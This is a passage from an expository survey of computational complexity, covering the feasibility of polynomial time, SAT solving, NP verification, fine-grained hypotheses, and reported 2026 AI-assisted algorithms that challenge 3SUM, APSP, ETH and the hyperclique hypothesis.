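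Smoothed analysis keeps polynomial time as the standard but no longer requires it in the worst case. Since P is defined by worst-case running time, defending the thesis with smoothed analysis concedes that a method can be feasible in practice without meeting that definition.

### Satisfiability in practice

For satisfiability, the gap between the worst case and practice is even wider. When Cook described the P versus NP problem, the best proven bound for formulas with three variables per clause was about 1.5^n steps for n variables, or about 10^176 steps for 1,000 variables. Solvers now handle some formulas from hardware and software verification with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses.

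Most of these solvers use the contradictions they reach to narrow the search. A formula consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. The solver picks a value for a variable and works out which other values this forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it traces the contradiction back to the choices responsible. For example, if making a and b both true always leads to a contradiction, the solver adds the clause "a is false or b is false" and goes back to an earlier choice. One clause this short can rule out a quarter of all assignments, and the solver may learn millions of clauses.

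A formula's size is a poor guide to whether a SAT solver can decide it. A formula stating that 31 pigeons fit into 30 holes, with no two in the same hole, has only 930 variables and is obviously unsatisfiable. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas as the number of holes grows. A solver without additional techniques for counting or symmetry fails at a few dozen holes. Random formulas with about 4.27 clauses per variable are also very hard, and proving that one has no solution can be impractical with several hundred variables.

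Random noise therefore cannot explain why satisfiability solvers succeed, although it may explain why the simplex method does. Industrial formulas seem to be easy because they have structure. For example, a circuit consists of modules with few connections between them, and noise would destroy this structure. No known measure of structure reliably predicts which large formulas a solver can solve. An engineer usually finds out by running the solver, and she could not have predicted the result from the thesis or a worst-case bound.

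### Do exponents fall once a problem is in P?

Defenders of the thesis can accept all these cases and point to the trend that Ladha and colleagues describe. The exponent for volume estimation fell from 23 to 3 in about 35 years, and the exponent for minor testing fell from 3 to almost 1. Cook's general defence is that a problem stops being a potential counterexample once someone finds a feasible algorithm for it. His example was recognising graphs that can be embedded in three-dimensional space without any two linked cycles. These graphs form a minor-closed family, so they can be recognised in polynomial time, but he knew of no feasible algorithm. Korhonen and colleagues report that a later algorithm took n² steps and that theirs takes n^(1+o(1)), although neither running time shows whether the constants are small enough.

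Another plausible reason for the trend is that the first polynomial algorithm for a problem usually depends on a new insight, and its discoverers only need to prove some polynomial bound, so they can be wasteful. According to Cousins and Vempala, the outer part of the volume algorithm, the chain of growing bodies, stayed the same until 2003. By then the exponent had fallen from 23 to 5 because of better random walks and better proofs about how quickly they spread out. Some of the decline therefore reflects a better understanding of the algorithm, which may have been far faster than n^23 from the beginning.

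But these are again well-known problems, which are not representative of P. Volume estimation attracted some of the best researchers in the field for decades and is connected with deep questions in geometry. A fair test would take all the problems that researchers first showed to be in P in some year, say 1990, and track each one's exponent over time, regardless of how famous the problem became.

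Cook's restriction to natural problems makes the thesis harder to test fairly. He generally doesn't count a class with a parameter as natural, and gives the example of graphs that can be drawn without crossings on a surface with k holes. This excludes many of the problems to which Robertson and Seymour's methods apply. There may be good reasons for the exclusion, but we should expect the thesis to look better when awkward cases are left out.

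Even if the trend is real, it concerns future research. By 1995, the exponent had already fallen from 23 to 7 or lower, but no practical program for estimating the volume of a general polytope appeared until much later. The problem's membership in P therefore did not help anyone who needed a volume that year.

### One instance and a lookup table

The objections so far dispute what membership in P implies about the inputs people meet. A deeper objection is that it implies nothing about them, because the definition of P does not constrain any finite set of inputs. For example, an algorithm that takes n² steps on every input up to size 10^12 and 2^n steps on larger ones is exponential, but no one will ever run it on an input large enough to notice. Conversely, a polynomial bound with a large enough constant is compatible with any behaviour on the inputs that anyone will ever see.

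Chess shows how much it matters whether the input size is fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem of deciding whether White can force a win from a given position on an n × n board, which takes exponential time. But the usual board has 64 squares and, under suitable rules for draws, only finitely many positions, so a program could store the right answer for each one and look it up. For the opening position alone, either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct program that takes a single step, but nobody knows which.

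For finite problems, then, running time alone is the wrong measure, because a program can contain precomputed answers. A table for three-colouring all graphs with 100 labelled vertices has 2^4950 entries, one for each possible set of edges, a number with about 1,490 digits. The table is no longer a trivial solution once program size counts as well as speed. But counting program size requires a limit on how large a program may be, which brings back the sorites paradox. Letting the limit grow with the input avoided an arbitrary cutoff, but this doesn't help when there is only one input size.

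### Numbers that are small enough

Michael Dummett discussed this difficulty in his 1975 essay "Wang's Paradox". The paradox, named after the logician Hao Wang, starts from the premises that 0 is small and that if n is small, so is n + 1. Together they imply, by induction, that every number is small. One can replace "small" with "feasible", meaning that somebody could actually write down a numeral for the number or count up to it.

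Dummett argued against strict finitism, the view that mathematics should deal only with the numbers and proofs that people can construct in practice. A strict finitist needs the feasible numbers to have no last member, since anyone who can write down n can also write down n + 1, and yet to lie entirely below some number that nobody could reach. Dummett compared them with the heartbeats in a childhood. A child is still a child one heartbeat later, but the number of heartbeats in a childhood has an upper limit. He concluded that the rules for using vague words such as "feasible" and "childhood" are incoherent, and that strict finitism fails because it depends on them.

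Rohit Parikh had already shown in 1971 that an incoherent set of rules can be safe to use. He took ordinary arithmetic and added a new predicate, "feasible", with roughly these axioms:

- 0 is feasible, and so is every number below a feasible one;
- if x and y are feasible, so are x + 1, x + y and x · y;
- a particular, extremely large number θ is not feasible.

The theory allows mathematical induction for statements of ordinary arithmetic but not for statements about feasibility, since otherwise a few lines would prove that every number is feasible. The theory is still inconsistent, because a long enough chain of additions shows that θ is feasible after all. Parikh proved that if θ is large enough, every derivation of a contradiction is too long for anyone to carry out. He also proved that any ordinary arithmetical statement with a sufficiently short proof in the theory is provable without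 the new axioms, so someone who uses them but writes only proofs of realistic length will never get a false result about numbers.

A θ of 10^12 would be far too small, because a short derivation shows that 10^12 is feasible. Ten additions of 1 show that 10 is feasible, and multiplication then gives 10², 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10⁸ · 10⁴ = 10^12. Using "for all" and "there is" can make these derivations much shorter, so θ has to be something like a tower of exponentials whose height exceeds the length of the longest proof anyone could write.

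Parikh's result helps to explain why the arguments for polynomial time are so persuasive. The rule that two feasible procedures combine into a feasible one fails when applied enough times. The corresponding rule for numbers in Parikh's theory is false in the same way, but it does no harm because the chains that would expose it are too long. The comparison is imperfect because real limits on time are much lower than θ, and a few combinations, such as the chain of ten quadratic procedures, can exceed them.

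### A lower bound for sentences of 610 symbols

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed that it is still possible to prove exact claims about a fixed input size. Their result first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis, and they published a full account in 2002. It concerns a formal language for talking about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers, with sentences such as "every nonempty finite set has a largest member". For every sentence in this language, an algorithm can determine whether it is true. Stockmeyer and Meyer asked how large a device would have to be to do this for all sentences of at most 610 symbols.

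The device is a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so it handles sentences only up to a fixed length. Any lookup table must be built out of gates, so the gate count includes precomputed answers that a program could store in its text. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that every circuit for this task has at least 10^125 gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit into the known universe.

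Stockmeyer and Meyer's proof starts from the fact that there are 2^(2^k) yes/no functions of k bits but far fewer small circuits, so some of these functions need very large circuits. They then showed that a short sentence in their language can describe such a function and state its value on a given input. A small circuit that decided whether each short sentence was true could therefore compute the function, which is impossible because the function needs a large circuit. Because they kept track of every constant, they obtained a numerical bound on circuit size for sentences of length 610 instead of a statement about all sufficiently large lengths.

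Some finite claims about difficulty are therefore meaningful, even though a table can solve any finite problem. But the method works because the language is so expressive that its decision problem is much harder than anything in NP. No comparable bound is known for three-colouring graphs with 100 vertices, or for satisfiability with 1,000 variables. The theorem also doesn't imply that any particular sentence of 610 symbols is hard, since a circuit with a constant output can decide that sentence correctly. To measure the difficulty of a single instance, one has to choose a particular procedure and count its steps.

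## How much work is it to check an NP certificate?

The definition of NP puts no limit on the exponent in a verifier's running time, so a problem whose fastest verifier takes n^50 steps counts as checkable. Complexity theorists proved in the 1970s that choosing a better certificate does not always make a fast check possible.

### Problems that no fast verifier can check

Let NTIME(t) be the class of problems that have a verifier taking O(t(n)) steps. The N stands for "nondeterministic", from an older description of NP in terms of machines that guess. Cook proved in *A hierarchy for nondeterministic time complexity* (1973) that whenever 1 ≤ r < s, NTIME(n^s) contains a problem that is not in NTIME(n^r). So for every k, NP contains problems that no verifier can check in O(n^k) steps, whatever certificates it uses.

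Seiferas, Fischer and Meyer (1978), in *Separating nondeterministic time complexity classes*, extended this to time limits that are much closer together, and Stanislav Žák simplified the proof in 1983. The general result is the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem. If a machine can compute the time limits t₁ and t₂ quickly enough, and t₁(n + 1)/t₂(n) tends to 0, then NTIME(t₂) contains a problem outside NTIME(t₁). For example, some problems have verifiers that take n² · log n steps but none that take n².

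The obvious proof of such a theorem defines a new problem for which nobody knows a suitable verifier. The proof lists all the verifiers that obey the smaller limit and makes the new problem's answer on the i-th input the opposite of the i-th verifier's answer, where a verifier's answer is yes if it accepts the input with at least one certificate. When the i-th verifier's answer is no, the new problem's answer is yes, and a certificate for it would have to show that the i-th verifier rejects every certificate. Nobody knows how to show this briefly in general, just as nobody knows short certificates for all graphs without a three-colouring.

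The solution is to postpone the disagreement. In the version in *CS 278* (Chen, 2025), each verifier V gets a range of input lengths, from n to an exponentially larger N, with one input of each length. At every length m below N, the new problem's answer is V's answer at length m + 1. The new verifier can use the same certificate as V, so it only has to run V on an input one symbol longer. At length N, the new answer is the opposite of V's answer at length n. Because N is exponentially larger than n, the new verifier has time to try every possible certificate for the short input. V cannot be a verifier for the new problem, because its answers would have to be the same at every length from n to N, yet opposite at n and N.

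The theorem needs no unproved assumption, which is unusual, since Fortnow and Santhanam (2016) describe hierarchy theorems as the only source of unconditional separations from polynomial-time classes. But the proof gives little information about where V fails. Chen's N is 2^(t₁(n)²), so if t₁(n) = n², a stretch that began at n = 10 would end at 2^10000. V might be wrong at only one length in between.

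*Robust Simulations and Significant Separations* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2010) reduced the stretch to polynomial length by running the chain through certificates. The blog post *A New Proof of the Nondeterministic Time Hierarchy* (2011) gives a compact version. It attaches a string y to an input x, and the new answer on xy is yes if V's answers on xy0 and xy1 are both yes. Once y is as long as a full certificate, the new answer is yes if V rejects x with y, which takes one run to test. If V were a verifier for this problem, its answer on x would be yes exactly when every certificate for x fails, and therefore exactly when its answer on x is no, which is a contradiction. With x of length 10 and t₁(n) = n², the chain now ends at a length of about 110. It is still open whether fast verifiers must fail at almost every length.

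### The usual certificates are quick to check

The problem in the proof was constructed only to defeat a list of verifiers. NP-complete problems that people wanted to solve for other reasons are usually much easier to check. In 1978 Claus-Peter Schnorr showed that satisfiability has a verifier that runs in quasi-linear time, which is n multiplied by a fixed power of log n. He also showed that every other problem with such a verifier can be translated into satisfiability in quasi-linear time. The logarithm adds little, since log₂ n stays below 40 for inputs of up to 10^12 symbols. Etienne Grandjean later found that most familiar NP-complete problems have a verifier that takes linear time on a random-access machine.

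The table gives step counts for three of these problems. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along the edges of a graph that visits each vertex exactly once. The subset sum problem is to decide whether some of the given numbers add up to a given target.

| Problem | Instance | Certificate | Work for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 1,000 variables, 4,270 clauses of three conditions | 1,000 bits | at most 12,810 lookups |
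| Hamiltonian cycle | 1,000 vertices | a list of all the vertices, 10,000 bits | 1,000 edge lookups, 1,000 vertices to tick off |
| Subset sum | 1,000 numbers of 1,000 bits each | 1,000 bits | at most 1,000 additions, or about 10^6 operations on bits |

The formula in the first row has the ratio of clauses to variables at which random formulas are very hard to solve, but to check an assignment, the verifier only looks up the variables in each clause until it finds a condition that holds. A machine with tapes cannot jump to the value of a variable, so it first sorts the 12,810 conditions by variable, reads them alongside the assignment, and then sorts them back into clauses. The logarithm comes from these sorts, each of which takes about 175,000 comparisons.

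For a Hamiltonian cycle, the verifier may not need to read the whole input. If the graph comes as a table with an entry for each of the 499,500 pairs of vertices, the verifier reads only 1,000 entries. In 2004 Grandjean and Frédéric Olive defined a class of graph problems whose verifiers run in time linear in the number of vertices alone, and showed that the Hamiltonian cycle problem belongs to it. Subset sum takes more work to check because the numbers are long, but the input has a million bits, so the check still takes time linear in the length of the input.

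Which problems people choose to study probably explains part of this pattern, and it may also explain the small exponents of well-known problems in P. People tend to pose problems whose solutions they would recognise, such as a route or a timetable that meets a list of simple conditions.

### Comparing a tour with a bound

A check can look easy even when no one knows how to do it in polynomial time, as in the Euclidean travelling salesman problem. The input is a set of points with whole-number coordinates and a whole number L, and the question is whether some closed tour of all the points has length at most L. The natural certificate is the order in which the tour visits the points. By Pythagoras's theorem, each distance is the square root of a whole number, so the verifier must decide whether a sum of square roots is at most L.

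Approximate square roots are good enough unless the sum is very close to L. For example, √2 + √41041 is smaller than 204 by about 0.000002. A verifier that rounds each root to four decimal places gets 1.4142 + 202.5858 = 204.0000, which doesn't show whether the true sum is above or below 204. More digits settle this case, but the verifier needs a way to determine how many digits are enough.

*An improved bound on sums of square roots via the subspace theorem* (2023) outlines the argument behind the best known guarantees. Changing the signs of the two roots in 204 − √2 − √41041 in every possible way gives four numbers. When these are multiplied, the roots cancel and the product is a nonzero whole number, so its size is at least 1. The other three factors are all smaller than 408, so the original difference is at least 1/408³, or about 0.000000015, and eight decimal places of each root are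 enough to determine the sign of the difference. With k roots, however, there are 2^k factors, and a verifier that relied on this argument would have to compute more than 10^15 digits for a tour of 50 points.

Real instances seem to need far fewer digits. According to *USSR is in P/poly* (2023), a number of digits roughly proportional to the length of the input suffices in practice, and researchers conjecture that the comparison is in P. But nobody has proved the conjecture, and a verifier must be right on every input. Michael Garey, Ronald Graham and David Johnson noted the difficulty in 1976, and Elder's *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* still called it a longstanding open problem on 25 November 2026. Elder shows that the sum can equal a whole number only if every number under a root is a perfect square, which is easy to test, so the only difficult cases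 are sums very close to a whole number but not equal to it. Because of these cases, nobody knows whether the Euclidean travelling salesman problem is in NP, although it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Other geometric problems have the same difficulty. *Convexity is overrated* (2026) proves that finding the length of a shortest path on the surface of a four-dimensional polytope is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, and leaves open whether the path problem is in NP. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, claims that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm could compare the sums if it had an oracle that decides whether a given verifier accepts more than half of all possible certificates, which is a much more powerful resource than a single certificate. The paper is dated 29 September 2026, and Meiburg states that ChatGPT wrote essentially all of it and that researchers are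 still working through the proof.

Programmers usually avoid the difficulty by rounding each distance to a whole number, as the TSPLIB collection of test instances does. The rounded problem is in NP, since its verifier only adds whole numbers. But rounding changes the problem, and the shortest tour after rounding may be slightly longer than another tour when measured by the exact distances.

### Trading a slow check for a long certificate

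Any polynomial-time check, however slow, can be broken into a long list of trivial ones. The idea comes from Cook's proof that satisfiability is NP-complete. Along with the certificate, the checker receives a record of the verifier's entire run and confirms that each bit of the record follows from earlier bits.

Producing a short list takes two stages. The first turns the verifier into a Boolean circuit. A direct translation needs gates for every memory cell at every step, since the machine might be reading any of them, and this makes on the order of t² gates for a run of t steps. Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer showed in 1979 how to rearrange the run so that the machine visits its cells in the same order whatever the data. This lengthens the run by a factor of about log t but requires only a few gates per step. The second stage, which Grigori Tseitin introduced in 1968, gives the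 output of each gate its own bit in the record and adds constraints that force this bit to be correct. For a gate that outputs c = "a and b", the constraints are:

- c is false or a is true;
- c is false or b is true;
- a is false, b is false or c is true.

Each constraint involves at most three bits, and the whole run yields O(t log t) constraints. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, describe this as the most efficient known translation into a single formula and say that improving it is a long-standing open problem. They also show how to remove most of the logarithm by writing a separate formula for each pattern in which the machine's heads might move. A certificate could specify the right pattern, but there would still be on the order of t constraints.

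The translation also explains how satisfiability can have a nearly linear check when some other problems in NP do not. If a problem has a slow verifier, each instance becomes a formula at least about as long as the verifier's run. The time to check is nearly linear in the length of that formula, not in the length of the original instance.

Consider an input of size n = 1,000 and a verifier that takes t = n³ = 10^9 steps. Since log₂ t is about 30, there are about 3 × 10^10 constraints if the hidden constant is 1, and in reality it is larger. Anyone could check one constraint at a glance, but checking all of them at one per second would take about 950 years. Carrying out the verifier's original steps at the same speed would take about 32 years, so the total work has grown thirtyfold. The certificate has also grown, from perhaps a thousand bits to almost four gigabytes, at about one bit per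 constraint.

Each constraint can be checked without knowing the results of the others. A checker can take them in any order without remembering anything or understanding the problem. A thousand checkers could share the work and finish in just under a year.

Checking a random sample of the constraints is unreliable, because a false record may violate only one. Suppose the verifier rejects a certificate, and a dishonest supplier records the run accurately but changes the last bit from "reject" to "accept". Every constraint may hold except one on the final gate. The supplier can put the false bit anywhere, so checking the end first isn't enough. Checking a million constraints at random, at one a second, would take eleven and a half days and have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of finding the violation. Sampling becomes reliable only with special encodings that spread any error over much of the record.

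### Length, total work and the difficulty of a step

The phrase "polynomial-time verifier" does not distinguish three quantities that can vary independently: the length of the certificate, the total work of checking it, and the difficulty of a single step. The definition of NP requires only that some polynomial bound the total work, and the hierarchy theorem implies that for some problems in NP this polynomial must have a large degree.

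Certificates can also become longer while the verifier stays the same. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) describes the nondeterministic time hierarchy as a hierarchy "among verifiers" and compares it with a hierarchy among the inputs to one fixed verifier, based on the length of their shortest proofs. Someone with a good proof checker may still face a theorem whose shortest proof is too long to read.

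The difficulty of a step depends on which operations the theory treats as elementary. On an idealised machine that adds and compares real numbers exactly, checking a tour of 1,000 points takes about 1,000 additions and one comparison. On a Turing machine, that comparison is not known to take polynomial time. Writing out the verifier's run, by contrast, makes each step trivial but increases the number of steps and the total work.

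The quantity that matters most depends on the checker. A laptop can read four gigabytes and test 3 × 10^10 constraints within minutes, but no person could. A person might manage one hard judgment that no one can program, but such a judgment isn't a step under the definition of NP.

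## Can fine-grained complexity replace "polynomial", and what is left of it after 2026?

Fine-grained complexity is the study of the exact exponents that the Cobham–Edmonds thesis ignores, for example whether a problem with a quadratic-time algorithm can also be solved in time n^1.9. A difference in exponent can determine whether a check is feasible. The 82-year comparison of every pair among 720,000 entries, for instance, would take about five weeks with a method that needed only n^1.5 steps.

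Showing that no such method exists requires proving a lower bound on the running time of every possible program, and such proofs are far out of reach. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that nobody has even proved that some problem in NP needs Boolean circuits of more than linear size. Researchers therefore assume that a few well-studied problems have no faster algorithms and derive the difficulty of other problems from those assumptions.

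The reductions behind NP-completeness are too crude for this purpose. If a reduction turns an input of size n into one of size n², a quadratic algorithm for the second problem gives only an n⁴ algorithm for the first. A fine-grained reduction keeps track of the exponent. Suppose the standard algorithms for problems A and B take a(n) and b(n) steps. A fine-grained reduction from A to B turns any algorithm for B that takes O(b(n)^(1−ε)) steps, for some ε > 0, into one for A that takes O(a(n)^(1−δ)) steps, for some δ > 0. So if A has no such improvement, neither does B.

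One of the earliest examples concerns moving a rod through a building. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) retells the argument, which Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars published in 1995. Suppose we have three lists of whole numbers and want to know whether some number in the second list is exactly halfway between a number in the first and a number in the third. The argument represents the lists as three parallel, equally spaced walls, each with a narrow hole at every position in its list. A rod longer than the space between the outer walls can cross only by sliding through three holes in a straight line, and three holes line up exactly when the middle one is halfway between the others. Any fast program for planning the rod's movements would therefore answer the question about the lists equally fast.

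### Four hypotheses

The question about the lists is a version of 3SUM, which asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method first sorts the numbers. Then, for each number a, it moves one pointer up from the smallest number and another down from the largest to find a pair that adds up to −a. Each search takes at most about n moves, so the total is O(n²).

The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every two vertices of a graph whose edges have lengths. A standard algorithm goes through the vertices one at a time and tests, for every pair of vertices, whether a detour through the current vertex shortens the best route found so far. For a graph with n vertices, this takes n³ tests.

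The other two hypotheses concern k-SAT, which is satisfiability restricted to formulas whose clauses list at most k conditions each. The four hypotheses are:

- the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH): for some ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps;
- the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH): for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in O(2^((1−ε)n)) steps;
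- the 3SUM hypothesis: no algorithm solves 3SUM in O(n^(2−ε)) steps for any ε > 0;
- the APSP hypothesis: no algorithm solves APSP in O(n^(3−ε)) steps for any ε > 0.

The last two allow only whole numbers of polynomial size. SETH implies ETH and is a much bolder claim. An algorithm that solved k-SAT in 2^(n/2) steps for every k would refute SETH but not ETH.

### From satisfiability to orthogonal vectors

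SETH is about exponential running times, but Ryan Williams showed in 2005 that it also has consequences for a quadratic-time problem called orthogonal vectors. The input is two lists of N vectors, each with d entries that are 0 or 1. The question is whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing all the pairs takes about N²·d steps.

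The reduction from k-SAT to orthogonal vectors splits a formula's n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible assignments. If the formula has m clauses, each assignment to a half becomes a vector with m entries, one per clause. An entry is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. This gives two lists of vectors, one for each half. A vector from the first list and one from the second are orthogonal exactly when, for every clause, at least one of the two half-assignments satisfies it. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the lists contain an orthogonal pair.

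For example, consider a formula with the clauses "x₁ or x₃", "not x₁ or x₄" and "not x₂ or not x₃".

| x₁, x₂ | Vector | x₃, x₄ | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 011 | true, true | 001 |
| true, false | 010 | true, false | 011 |
| false, true | 101 | false, true | 100 |
| false, false | 100 | false, false | 110 |

The vectors 010 and 001 are orthogonal, and the corresponding assignment (x₁ true, x₂ false, x₃ and x₄ true) satisfies all three clauses. The vector 101, which corresponds to x₁ false and x₂ true, is not orthogonal to any vector in the other list, because the first clause then requires x₃ to be true and the third requires it to be false.

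Now suppose that an algorithm could solve the orthogonal vectors problem in N^(2−ε) steps, times some polynomial in d. With N = 2^(n/2) and d = m, it would solve k-SAT in

(2^(n/2))^(2−ε) = 2^((1−ε/2)n)

steps, times a polynomial in m. Writing down the lists takes only about 2^(n/2)·m steps. For fixed k there are at most O(n^k) different clauses, so the polynomial factor is negligible beside 2^(εn/2). The saving of ε/2 is the same for every k, which contradicts SETH.

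The vectors in this argument may be long, but a lemma by Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Francis Zane shortens them. For any δ > 0, it replaces a k-SAT formula with at most 2^(δn) formulas, each with at most C·n clauses, where C depends on k and δ. The original formula is satisfiable if and only if at least one of the new ones is. If δ is less than ε/2, running the algorithm on all of them still contradicts SETH. The vectors now have C·n entries, which is 2C·log₂ N.

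Researchers derived quadratic lower bounds for many everyday tasks from the orthogonal vectors problem. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that, if SETH holds, no algorithm can compute the smallest number of single-letter edits between two texts of length n in time n^(2−ε) for any ε > 0.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of the four hypotheses with algorithms that solve 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and APSP in O(n^2.9995). Anthropic's model Claude discovered the underlying algorithm and checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm. The paper is a preprint. The closest thing to an independent review is the follow-up work that Chukhin lists, which includes several papers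 with simpler proofs or faster algorithms for 3SUM.

Both results come from one matrix multiplication algorithm. Let X be a table with N rows and D columns and Y a table with D rows and N columns, where D is at most N^(1/18). Their product has N² entries, of which only N²/√D are wanted. Computing the wanted entries one at a time takes D multiplications each, or N²·√D in total. Fast matrix multiplication computes the whole product in slightly more than N² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams compute the wanted entries in O(N²/D^0.063) operations, fewer than it would take to write down the whole product. They started from Don Coppersmith's 1982 matrix multiplication method and removed the operations needed only for unwanted entries. They had previously tried this with other methods without success.

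If X and Y record which vertices of a graph are neighbours, each entry of the product counts the two-step routes between two vertices. The algorithm can then determine which edges of a sparse graph lie in a triangle. Researchers had already reduced 3SUM and APSP to this problem to show that it was hard. The same reductions turned a fast algorithm for triangles into fast algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and other problems, such as comparing two trees.

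The savings are tiny. Ignoring constants, the new bound for 3SUM halves the number of steps when n^0.0008 = 2, or n = 2^1250, which is about 10^376. For APSP, the previous record, also by Ryan Williams, was n³ divided by 2^(c√log n) for some constant c. If c = 1, the new bound is better only for graphs with more than 2^4,000,000 vertices.

### Two claimed refutations of ETH

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and, a few hours later, Anthropic announced that their models had refuted ETH. For every fixed k, both companies' algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula in

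2^O(n·log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than εn for any ε > 0, so either algorithm, if correct, refutes both ETH and SETH. Neither would show that P = NP, because the running time is still far from polynomial.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. The formula has the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", and five of its eight assignments are satisfying. Because the clauses share x₂, one can't count the solutions of each separately and multiply. The method therefore replaces x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1−T)·x₂ + T·x₃, where T is an adjustable number. The count becomes the polynomial 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only x₃, so the formula splits into two independent parts and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The value 3 and the slope −2 at that point determine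 the line, and its value at T = 0 is the true count of 5. In general the polynomial has a high degree, and most of the work is finding enough values of T at which the formula almost splits into independent parts.

Anthropic's method rewrites the count as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, computes each term in whatever order requires the least computation, and repeats this on the resulting smaller problems.

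Both companies published Lean formalizations. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's formalization proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper but still refutes ETH. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed ETH, are organising an independent review with Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an interview with all three in the week of the announcements, describes the review as under way, as do Dias and Lima. Around the same time, Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported that no person had yet gone through the proofs in full.

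None of these accounts gives an outcome. Later papers differ on whether they treat the refutation as established. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) states that ETH is false, while *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (Ko, 2026) says only that the two manuscripts claim to refute it. Ko's wording is safer until the review's outcome is known, although two different algorithms with formal proofs are strong evidence against ETH.

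### When would the new algorithms be faster?

If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the new bound for a formula with a million variables would be about 2^706,000 steps. The older bound of 1.5^n for 3-SAT is about 2^585,000, so the new algorithm has the worse guarantee at that size, though both bounds are too large to be useful.

The real constants are much larger. OpenAI's paper doesn't give any, so Dias and Lima tried several possible values and calculated how many variables a formula would need before the paper's general bound beat trying all 2^n assignments. With a constant of 2, it would need about 10^32 variables, with 3 about 10^126, and with 10 about 10^3517. They then traced the constants through the proof of OpenAI's sharper bound, which applies to formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. That bound is no better than exhaustive search unless the number of variables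 and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. A formula that long would have far more symbols than the universe has atoms.

In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, Majdoddin (2026) calculates the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover is at about 2^33858 clauses, or 10^10192. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates it at 2^(2.2·10^12) variables. Majdoddin also attributes to Anthropic's own paper a remark that uses a weaker baseline, trying all the assignments, and puts the advantage at log m > 8000 for m clauses, which is more than 10^2400 clauses.

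Even with better bookkeeping, these algorithms are galactic, meaning that they gain only on inputs far too large to occur in practice. Majdoddin lowers the two crossover sizes to about 2^420 clauses and 2^(8.6·10^9) variables, and argues that the structure of the method accounts for the rest of the gap. No algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's and all of Majdoddin's improvements can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

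### The hyperclique hypothesis and a short-lived substitute

After the 3SUM hypothesis was refuted, Fischer suggested using the k-AP hypothesis instead for geometric problems such as the one with the rod. The hypothesis is that, for any fixed k ≥ 4, no algorithm can decide in O(N^(2−ε)) steps whether a set of whole numbers up to N contains k equally spaced members. The old proofs needed hardly any change. With k walls instead of three, the rod gets through only if k holes lie in a straight line, which means that their positions are equally spaced. Fischer trusted the hypothesis because the new algorithms relied on techniques for combining three tables of numbers, which nobody had extended to four.

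In November 2026, Fischer refuted the suggestion himself in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*. The paper mainly refutes an older hypothesis about hypergraphs, in which an edge can join more than two vertices. In the simplest case, every edge joins three vertices, and the problem is to find four vertices whose four triples are all edges. Exhaustive search takes n⁴ steps, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm takes n^(4−ε). Fischer's algorithm takes O(n^3.99999), and similar savings hold for larger edges and larger cliques.

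The algorithm depends on an identity that is easy to check by multiplying out:

ab + cd = ad + cb + (a − c)(b − d).

Applied to matrices, the identity changes which factors are multiplied together in a sum of products and adds a correction term. Earlier work had shown that no method of a standard algebraic kind can run faster than n⁴ if it combines the four tables in one fixed order. The algorithm uses the identity repeatedly to break the sum into parts and evaluates each part in whichever of two orders is faster. The identity also appears in Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT.

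The result also refutes the k-AP hypothesis, through a known reduction. An algorithm that finds such a set of four vertices in T(n) steps gives one that finds four equally spaced numbers in O(T(√N)) steps. With T(n) = n^3.99999, this is O(N^1.999995). Fischer discloses that the result came almost entirely from ChatGPT and Claude, takes full responsibility for it, and mentions no independent review.

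### What survives

The reductions remain correct, because they show only that a fast algorithm for one problem would yield a fast algorithm for another. But a reduction from 3SUM is no longer evidence that a problem is hard. The same would hold for a reduction from 3-SAT if the review confirms the October results. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his papers could be affected.

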